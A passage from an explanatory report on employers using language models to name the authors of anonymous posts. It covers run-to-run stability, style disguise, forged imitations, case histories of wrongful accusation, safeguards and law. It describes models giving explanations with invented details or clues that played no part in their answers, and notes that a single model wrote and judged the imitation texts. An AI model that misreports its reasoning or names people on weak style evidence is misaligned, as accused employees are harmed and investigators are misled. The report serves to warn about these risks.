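Desai and colleagues also ran Fable five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. Its accuracy ranged from 29.9% to 31.1% across the runs, but it gave the same name all five times for only 404 comments (32.6%). That name was right for 310 of them and wrong for the other 94.

When Fable gave the same name in every run, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 30% for a single run. Its answers varied for 836 comments, and it never named the right author for 690 of them.

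Repeating a search is a good way to discard guesses. Wen and Li, for example, required the same name in three of four runs. But repetition can't confirm a name, because every run relies on the same text and the same training data. A model that names the wrong person from a property manager's emails may make the same mistake in all five runs.

Stability also depended on how familiar Fable was with the user. Fable was right in all five runs for 93% of comments by the most familiar users, but for only 0.4% of comments by completely unfamiliar users.

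### Rewriting by AI

A writer can ask a model to disguise their style before posting. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to keep the meaning but make the author harder to recognise. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the writer from the originals and from the rewrites.

| Texts | Right before rewriting | Right after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
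| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Public journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting removed more than 60% of the right answers for private reviews but less than 10% for papers. It keeps the facts and opinions, so a rewritten version of the depot post would still mention the signed lease and the three moves. Rewriting also gave little protection to writers who were very familiar to Opus. Opus correctly named the writer for 32 of their 34 stories before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards.

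Rewriting a text can protect its writer but lead a model to name a colleague instead. If a model always gives a name, each right answer that rewriting prevents becomes a wrong one. On the private reviews, that would be about 26 extra wrong names for every 100 texts. Desai and colleagues didn't report whom the models named for the rewritten texts.

Many employees already use AI to polish their writing without meaning to hide their identity. Fable named the author of 45% of the public journal reviews that Pangram labelled human, but only 24% of those it labelled partly AI. Reviewers who use AI may also be less well known, which could explain part of the gap. Kiefer and colleagues found no measurable fall in accuracy on texts from 2023 to 2025, but they didn't know how many members of the fan fiction site had used AI.

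### Imitation and framing

A person can also deliberately make a text look like someone else wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the usernames and subreddits of 565 Reddit users and had it write two comments in each user's style. They then asked Opus who had written each comment.

| Opus rated the user as familiar | Opus could identify the user's real comments | Users | Users named for at least one imitation |
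|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Yes | No | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| No | Yes | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| No | No | 149 | 0 |

An employee who has published a lot is therefore easier both to identify and to frame. Suppose that a model recognises such an employee's real posts 90% of the time and imitations of them 45% of the time. A real post is then only twice as likely as an imitation to produce a match. The match might be strong evidence against an ordinary colleague having written the post in their own style, but it would be only weak evidence against forgery. To determine whether the post was forged, the employer would need another kind of evidence, such as a record of which device sent it.

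The experiment may overstate the danger because the same model, Opus, wrote and judged the imitations. Opus may have recognised its own idea of a user, which another model or a human reader might not share. No imitation worked for the 149 users whom Opus neither knew nor could identify, so an employee with no public writing is hard to frame this way.

A forger inside the company could instead give a model a colleague's emails to imitate. Desai and colleagues cite research in which pre-2026 models struggled to imitate ordinary writers from a few samples. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports in its title that verification methods can withstand such imitations. But the case of the man who copied his wife's semicolons suggests that a human imitator can defeat some methods.

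### Why a persuasive explanation is weak evidence

Suppose a model attributes the depot post to the property manager and explains that she uses British spelling, worked on the last two moves and has a child about to change schools. All of this could be true of both her and the person who actually wrote the post.

Desai and colleagues checked how often such claims are true. They took 20,000 explanations that models gave for their answers about the ICML reviews, from every model in that test except Fable. The explanations contained 107,645 observations, most of which described the review itself or speculated about the reviewer. Only 8,448 were claims that could be checked against outside sources. Argon, with access to a search engine, checked 5,477 of these. It could assess 5,414 and found support for 95.9% of them.

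The four models named the right reviewer for only 5% to 49% of the full set of reviews. DeepSeek, which was right 5% of the time, made about a quarter of the checkable claims. Even if every unsupported claim had come from DeepSeek, roughly five out of six of its claims would still have been true. The study didn't compare explanations for right and wrong names, but these figures leave little doubt that true claims often accompany wrong names.

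A model can also name the right writer but give a false reason. Adewumi and colleagues quote an answer in which Llama 2 correctly attributes a passage of *Crime and Punishment* to Dostoevsky, but places it in a chapter called "The Pro and the Contra". The chapters of that novel have no titles, and "Pro and Contra" is the title of a part of *The Brothers Karamazov*.

A model's explanation may even include clues that had no effect on its answer. In a separate test by Desai and colleagues, Opus classified texts as written by people or by AI. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, it used a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, no more of its classifications changed than when they ran the same documents twice.

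A vague explanation is a warning that the name may be wrong, because Fable was more often wrong when it described the writer only in general terms, such as "a researcher" or "an anonymous reviewer". When the explanation is specific, the manager needs to ask how many other employees the same facts would fit.

### Why the error rates cannot be pooled

One set of answers can produce several error rates. In the test by Berman and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name for 60% of the quotations and no name for another 13%, so it failed to give the right name for 73%. Of the names it gave, 69% were wrong. Adewumi and colleagues report a "hallucination index", which has a more complicated formula but equals the share of passages that received a wrong name. For *Roderick Random*, it was 0.87.

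The studies also differ in whether they count texts or people, who was in the pool, and whether a model could decline to answer, so an average of their error rates would not predict how often an employer would accuse the wrong person.

| Study | Task | What counts as an error | Was "no name" allowed? | Why the rate can't be pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Name the author of one text from memory | Any wrong name, though any coauthor of a paper is right | Yes, but the main prompt discouraged it, and accuracy leaves out refusals | It depends on how many of the writers the model knows |
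| Berman and colleagues | Name the source of a short quotation | A wrong name, with missing names in a separate count | Yes | The quotations come from public figures and may be in the training data |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Name the author of a passage from a classic book | A wrong name, with "unknown" in a separate count | Yes | The models were small and old, and the books are famous |
| Lermen and colleagues, web search | Find the person behind an online profile | A wrong person, with "no name" in a separate count | Yes | Every Hacker News user in the test had a findable identity |
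| Huang and colleagues, Enron emails | Pick the author from 10 or 20 candidates | Any wrong pick | No | The author was always on the list |
| Wyss and Overdorf | Pick the author from a list of Reddit users | Any wrong pick | No | In the test without the true author, every pick is wrong |
| Alipoormolabashi and colleagues | Rank everyone in a large pool | An innocent person in the top ranks more often than chance predicts | No | A high rank is not yet an accusation |
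| Kiefer and colleagues | Decide whether two texts have the same author | A false match or a missed match | No | Half of the pairs had the same author, but almost no pairs on a staff list do |
| Flynt | Judge employees from simulated company records | A flag on an innocent employee | Yes, the model could clear people | The task was to find insider threats, not the author of a text |

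## Cases in which the wrong person was accused

### Victoria Coates and "Anonymous"

In September 2018 the *New York Times* published an opinion article by an unnamed official who claimed to be resisting President Trump from inside his administration. The same writer published a book, *A Warning*, in November 2019. Some White House staff wrongly concluded that the author was Victoria Coates, the deputy national security adviser. In October 2020 Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, announced that he was the author (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Former DHS official says he wrote 'Anonymous' Trump critique* (2020)), and the *Times* and the book's publisher confirmed it.

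The main document in the case is an unsigned 15-page memo from December 2019, titled "Identity of Anonymous", which the news site Politico later obtained. According to The Independent's *Top Trump adviser had colleague exiled from White House*, it described Anonymous as a woman with several children, an experienced writer and a Middle East expert with hawkish views on Iran. It didn't name Coates, but the details pointed to her. Raw Story's *Top Trump adviser ruined colleague's career with false allegations of disloyalty* reports that three former officials told Politico that Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, wrote the memo.

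These accounts of the memo describe a profile of the author, not a comparison of writing styles. The evidence for a style comparison is weaker. Political Wire's *Peter Navarro Hunts for 'Anonymous'* (2020) quotes a Daily Beast report in which an unnamed source said that Navarro was analysing the book's language and phrases. Sperry's *Here's 'Anonymous,' Trump Aides Say, and How They Outed Her* (2020) cites unnamed sources who said that investigators had run Coates's published work through authorship software and found a match. The investigators declined to give Sperry the details, so outsiders can't tell which program they used or whether they tried it on anyone else.

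Sperry then made his own comparison in a companion article, *Coates Linguistic Fingerprints Appear to Match Those of Anonymous* (2020). He listed nearly 60 words and phrases that Coates and the anonymous author both used, including "albeit", "lament", "robust" and "like-minded". He accepted that no single example was conclusive but thought there were too many to be a coincidence.

Any two large bodies of text can be expected to share a long list of words. *A Warning* runs to 260 pages, and Coates had published books, dozens of columns and a doctoral thesis. Suppose the book contains 400 fairly uncommon words and phrases, and any prolific writer on foreign policy has used 15% of them over 20 years. An innocent writer would then share 60 of them. Sperry's list would be evidence against Coates only if other officials shared far fewer, and Sperry gave no figures for anyone else. One of his most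 striking examples was "sextant", which Coates had used about actual measurements in a book on Pompeii, whereas the anonymous author used it as a metaphor for moral values.

The investigators also inferred that the author was a woman, because the book criticized Trump for calling professional women "sweetie" and "honey". This ruled out the real author, who was a man. According to Sperry's sources, the investigators had dropped more than 30 other suspects by then, which may have made them too confident in the remaining name.

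Other clues fitted Coates but were weak evidence. She had the same literary agency as the anonymous author, but so did several other former officials. She was late with a manuscript, and investigators believed she had been busy writing *A Warning*. A Reddit user with a nickname she had once blogged under had asked whether an employer could sue over an anonymous article, but the question, whoever posted it, had nothing to do with who wrote Taylor's book.

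On 20 February 2020 the National Security Council announced that Coates was moving to the Department of Energy. Officials disagreed about the reason. A senior official insisted that the move was unrelated to the speculation (Fortune, *Amid 'Anonymous' fallout, National Security Council adviser reassigned*, 2020). Officials told CNN that Navarro's campaign had made her workplace untenable and that she had started looking for a way to leave (CNN, *Trump's top trade adviser pushed that now-departed NSC official was Anonymous*). Another official later told Politico that the memo had undoubtedly got her fired, although the chief of staff who received it had dismissed it. The accusation very probably contributed to her departure, but nobody has published a document that gives it as the reason.

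### Steven Hatfill and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax to politicians and news organisations in the United States, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The following year the attorney general, John Ashcroft, called Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, a "person of interest". Prison Legal News' *Army Scientist Paid $5.8 Million to Settle Anthrax Accusations Defamation Suit* reports that investigators put him under surveillance around the clock.

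Donald Foster, an English professor who had helped to expose the anonymous author of the political novel *Primary Colors*, advised the FBI on the letters. He set out his suspicions of Hatfill in the October 2003 issue of *Vanity Fair*, and *Reader's Digest* printed a shorter version. His "literary forensics" went well beyond style. He compared Hatfill's travels with the postmarks on letters, and studied old interviews and an unpublished novel in which Hatfill described a biological attack. The novel showed that Hatfill had thought about such attacks, but so had many other people who worked on defences against them.

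Foster had already made a well-known error when he attributed a 1612 funeral poem to Shakespeare, based partly on a computer analysis of its vocabulary. In 2002 he conceded that another scholar had made a better case that the playwright John Ford wrote it, and said he had not studied Ford's work closely enough before ruling him out. Foster had left the right author out of his serious candidates, as the White House had with Taylor.

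Hatfill sued Foster and both publishers for defamation. A federal judge ruled in November 2005 that the case could proceed (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Defamation lawsuit over anthrax story can continue* (2005)), but the parties settled in February 2007, so no court decided whether the article was defamatory. *Dr. Steven J. Hatfill's Defamation Lawsuit Against Vanity Fair and Readers Digest*, published by Hatfill's lawyer, Zavareei, contains the statements that ended the dispute. In them, Foster and the owner of *Vanity Fair* said they had never meant to imply that Hatfill was guilty, and retracted any such implication.

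The government's settlement concerned a different complaint, in which Hatfill accused the Justice Department of violating his privacy by leaking details of the investigation to reporters. In June 2008 the department agreed to pay him $2.825 million at once and $150,000 a year for 20 years (JURIST's *DOJ Hatfill anthrax settlement may moot contempt case against reporter Locy* (2008)), without admitting liability (ABA Journal's *Scientist to Get $5.8M Settlement from DOJ in Anthrax Case*). That August it announced that another army scientist had carried out the attacks alone. He had died before prosecutors could charge him.

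Louisiana State University dismissed Hatfill in September 2002, a month after the Justice Department told it not to use him on projects that the department funded. Foster's article came out more than a year later, so it did not cause the dismissal, but it brought the suspicion of him to a large new audience while he was trying to clear his name. It is unclear how much Foster's earlier advice influenced the FBI.

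### The Post Office and its computer records

The UK Post Office scandal is strong evidence of what can happen when an organisation trusts its computer records over the people they incriminate. It involved accounting records, not anonymous writing, so it does not show how often style or content points to the wrong author.

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Faults in the software sometimes made branch accounts show losses that had never happened. The Post Office demanded the money from the postmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false data. Some Post Office employees also knew or should have known, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data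 was always accurate". Postmasters complained almost from the start, but no court accepted their main claims until 2019.

The figures below are from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, including its chapter on the people harmed, *Categories of persons affected*.

| Effect | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Eligible claimants in the compensation schemes | About 10,000 |
| Convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data | About 1,000 |
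| Prosecuted but not convicted | 50–60, possibly more |
| Told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide | At least 59, of whom 10 attempted it |
| Told the inquiry that they had abused alcohol | 19 |
| Died by suicide because of Horizon, according to their families | 13 |

These are counts of known cases, not rates, and the true numbers could be higher. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the inquiry, could not establish that Horizon caused all 13 deaths, but he considered it a real possibility.

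Most postmasters were contractors, but the Post Office's own counter staff could also face disciplinary proceedings, suspension or dismissal because of Horizon data. The inquiry did not examine those proceedings in detail. An employee wrongly accused over an anonymous post is unlikely to face prison or a demand for thousands of pounds, so the harm would usually be less severe than in the Horizon cases.

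Williams thought that many postmasters had probably pleaded guilty to false accounting because their lawyers told them it would make prison less likely. In a workplace investigation, an innocent employee might likewise accept a warning or resign with a good reference, and the employer might take that as confirmation that it had found the author.

### Cases that involve a language model

No case has yet come to light in which a language model's answer about authorship led an employer to accuse the wrong employee.

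In the most prominent recent dispute over leaks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The researchers denied this in an open letter, and OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" (Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026)). Nobody has shown that the accusation was false. The accusation concerned information allegedly shared with an outside organisation, not an anonymous text, and it is unclear whether OpenAI used the leak-hunting model that The Information had described in February.

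A wrong accusation can also spread without a language model. The Daily Beast's *Innocent Woman Smeared as 'Bomber' After Gabbard Goon's DIY Probe* reports that an aide to the US director of national intelligence wrote a secret memo linking a former police officer to an attempted bombing. The memo leaked, and a website wrongly named her as the bomber.

If a model named the wrong employee, the public would probably not hear about it. A manager can ask a chatbot in private and then give another reason for a dismissal, such as a restructuring. The employee may never learn that a model was involved. *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* (IBTimes UK, 2026), a thinly sourced story, describes workers who learned that their boss was consulting ChatGPT on such decisions only because they shared accounts with him. An employee who does find out may sign a settlement that forbids them to talk about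 it.

Even an employee who speaks publicly usually can't prove that the model was wrong unless the real author comes forward. An author who has just seen a colleague punished has a strong reason to keep quiet. Taylor identified himself because he wanted to influence an election six days away. If he hadn't, Coates might still be the leading suspect. The lack of known cases is therefore poor evidence that such mistakes are rare.

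### What a false accusation costs

The person accused can lose work even if the employer never makes a formal finding. Coates had feared for her job before her transfer, although her boss had recently promoted her (Hounshell, 2020, *Anonymous 'A Warning' author not top National Security Council worker Victoria Coates*). Some convicted postmasters lost professional qualifications and later had to take jobs below their abilities. Others sold their homes or spent their pensions to cover shortfalls that didn't exist.

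Clearing someone rarely restores their reputation completely. Sperry's articles about Coates remain online, with an editor's note at the top saying that Taylor's admission conflicts with them. Acquitted postmasters found that the press covered their acquittals far less than the charges, and some of their neighbours continued to shun them.

An investigation can damage a person's health before it reaches a conclusion. Williams wrote, from his experience as a barrister and judge, that even a scrupulously fair interview under caution is likely to be deeply unpleasant, especially for someone who has never been in trouble. An employee interviewed by their company does not face prison, but their income may depend on the outcome.

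Defending oneself takes money and time. Coates had a lawyer, who was still speaking for her the day after Taylor's admission (The Washington Times, 2020). Hatfill waited more than three years after the *Vanity Fair* article for a retraction, and almost six years after Ashcroft's remark for the government to pay him. Compensation can be slow even when nobody disputes the injustice. When Williams published his findings in July 2025, more than 3,000 claims in the largest Horizon scheme were unresolved, and some claimants had waited five years (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*).

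Accusing one person can also bring suspicion on others. Sperry's sources said that White House investigators were looking into at least four more officials suspected of colluding with Coates. The dismissed OpenAI researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That is the researchers' own account, but the fear is easy to understand, because staff who see a colleague punished for an anonymous post can't tell whether the employer found the right person. Posting looks dangerous to them, and so does having any known complaint, since they might be punished for somebody else's post.

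The employer pays for the mistake too, because it stops looking for the real author.

### Why a style match is hard to rebut

An innocent person's first response is to deny the accusation, but a denial is almost worthless as evidence because guilty people usually deny it too. Coates denied being the author, and Taylor, who was the author, also denied it repeatedly. If every innocent employee and 95% of guilty ones would deny writing the post about the depot, a denial lowers the odds that an employee is guilty by only 5%.

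Those who suspected Coates could dismiss any denial, because the anonymous author had promised in the introduction to *A Warning* to deny writing it. Sperry pointed this out when the literary agency said that Coates wasn't the author. According to a former superior, Coates also denied it during a security clearance review. That denial was better evidence of her innocence than a statement to the press, because lying in such a review is a crime and the real author would be less likely to risk it.

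The accused can't dispute most of the clues, because they are true. Coates did write "albeit", and the property manager in the depot example does use British spelling. The property manager could reply that many of her colleagues fit the same description, but she would need their emails to prove it, and only the employer has those.

An alibi is also hard to find, because a person can write 57 words on a phone in two minutes, or write them at home and post them the next day. A new writing sample doesn't help much, since a guilty employee could disguise their style and an innocent employee's style might still resemble the post's. And if the employer has committed the prosecutor's fallacy, it already believes the chance of innocence is tiny.

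If a language model named the employee, the employee also has to rebut a persuasive explanation that may not reflect what the model relied on.

### The case for investigating, and the safeguards

Employers have good reasons to investigate some leaks and anonymous posts. A stolen customer list exposes customers to fraud, a leaked takeover plan allows illegal share dealing, and an anonymous post may contain a threat against a colleague. A company that loses personal data in the EU usually has 72 hours to notify the regulator, so it has to find out quickly what happened. The FBI also had good reason to look for the writer of the anthrax letters.

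This argument is strongest when the employer needs a name to prevent further harm. It is much weaker for the post about the depot. The company could confirm that it has signed the lease and apologise for the way staff found out without knowing who wrote the post. If it is worried about confidential documents, it can restrict access to them without accusing anyone.

If an employer does need a name, several safeguards would reduce the risk of punishing the wrong person.

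The National Research Council advises treating a failed polygraph screening test only as a reason to investigate further, and the same advice suits style matches. US law has a similar rule for lie detectors, though it doesn't cover language models. When the law lets private employers use a lie detector in a theft investigation, they may not dismiss someone over the result without additional supporting evidence.

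The number of clues matters less than whether they would look different if the suspect were innocent. Investigators had at least six kinds of evidence against Coates, including her politics, her biography and her agent, but nearly all of it would have looked the same if she had not written the book. A record that a post came from a particular employee's phone is much better corroboration, provided nobody else had the phone.

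An accused employee should see the evidence in enough detail to challenge it. If the evidence includes a model's answer, the employee should see the prompt, the writing samples, the number of times the investigator ran the search and every other name that came up. The employer may have to hide the identities of other suspects, but it can still reveal how many there were and how closely they matched.

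**Independent review.** The reviewer should be someone who didn't lead the search and has no quarrel with the suspect. One check resembles a police line-up. The reviewer, or a model, receives unsigned samples by the suspect and nine colleagues and has to pick the one closest to the anonymous post. An innocent suspect whose writing is no closer to the post than the others' still has a 10% chance of being picked. The result can therefore multiply the odds that the suspect is the author by at most ten. The colleagues' writing also has to resemble the post about as closely as the suspect's does. If the employer chose the suspect for their style and the colleagues at random, the line-up would only repeat the original search.

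The employee needs a chance to respond before the employer decides anything. They may know that a backup program opened the file, that a colleague uses the same phrases or that half the office heard the news at lunch. Williams concluded that victims will never believe a compensation scheme is independent if the organisation accused of the wrongdoing runs it, and he recommended that a permanent public body run such schemes instead. A company could similarly let someone outside its management hear appeals.

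### What the law gives an accused employee

US law offers most private employees little protection. In every state except Montana, an employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason, so firing a person because of an honest mistake about who wrote a post is not in itself illegal. Union contracts often require good cause for dismissal. Federal labour law also protects most employees below management level who act together over working conditions, as well as those whose employer wrongly believes they did. An employee can sue for defamation, but the law gives employers some latitude for statements they make in good faith during an investigation.

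Government employees have more legal protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that if public employees have a legal right to keep their jobs, their employer must tell them the charges and the evidence and let them respond before dismissing them. In 2016 it let a New Jersey police officer sue after his superiors demoted him because they mistakenly believed he was campaigning for a mayoral candidate.

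In the EU, employees can ask for a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them. This could include a model's answer naming them, although the employer may withhold parts to protect other people. EU data protection law also restricts decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. This rule may apply even if a manager approves the decision, because the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The EU's AI Act classes systems intended for decisions about dismissal as high-risk, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems.

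EU whistleblowing rules protect people who report breaches of EU law, including those who report anonymously and are later identified. The rules would not normally cover a complaint about a depot move, and it is less clear what protection they give someone the employer mistakes for the whistleblower.

Dismissal is mainly a matter for national law. German courts allow an employer to dismiss someone on strong suspicion alone, but only after hearing the employee's side, so an employer there could follow the rules and still dismiss the wrong person.
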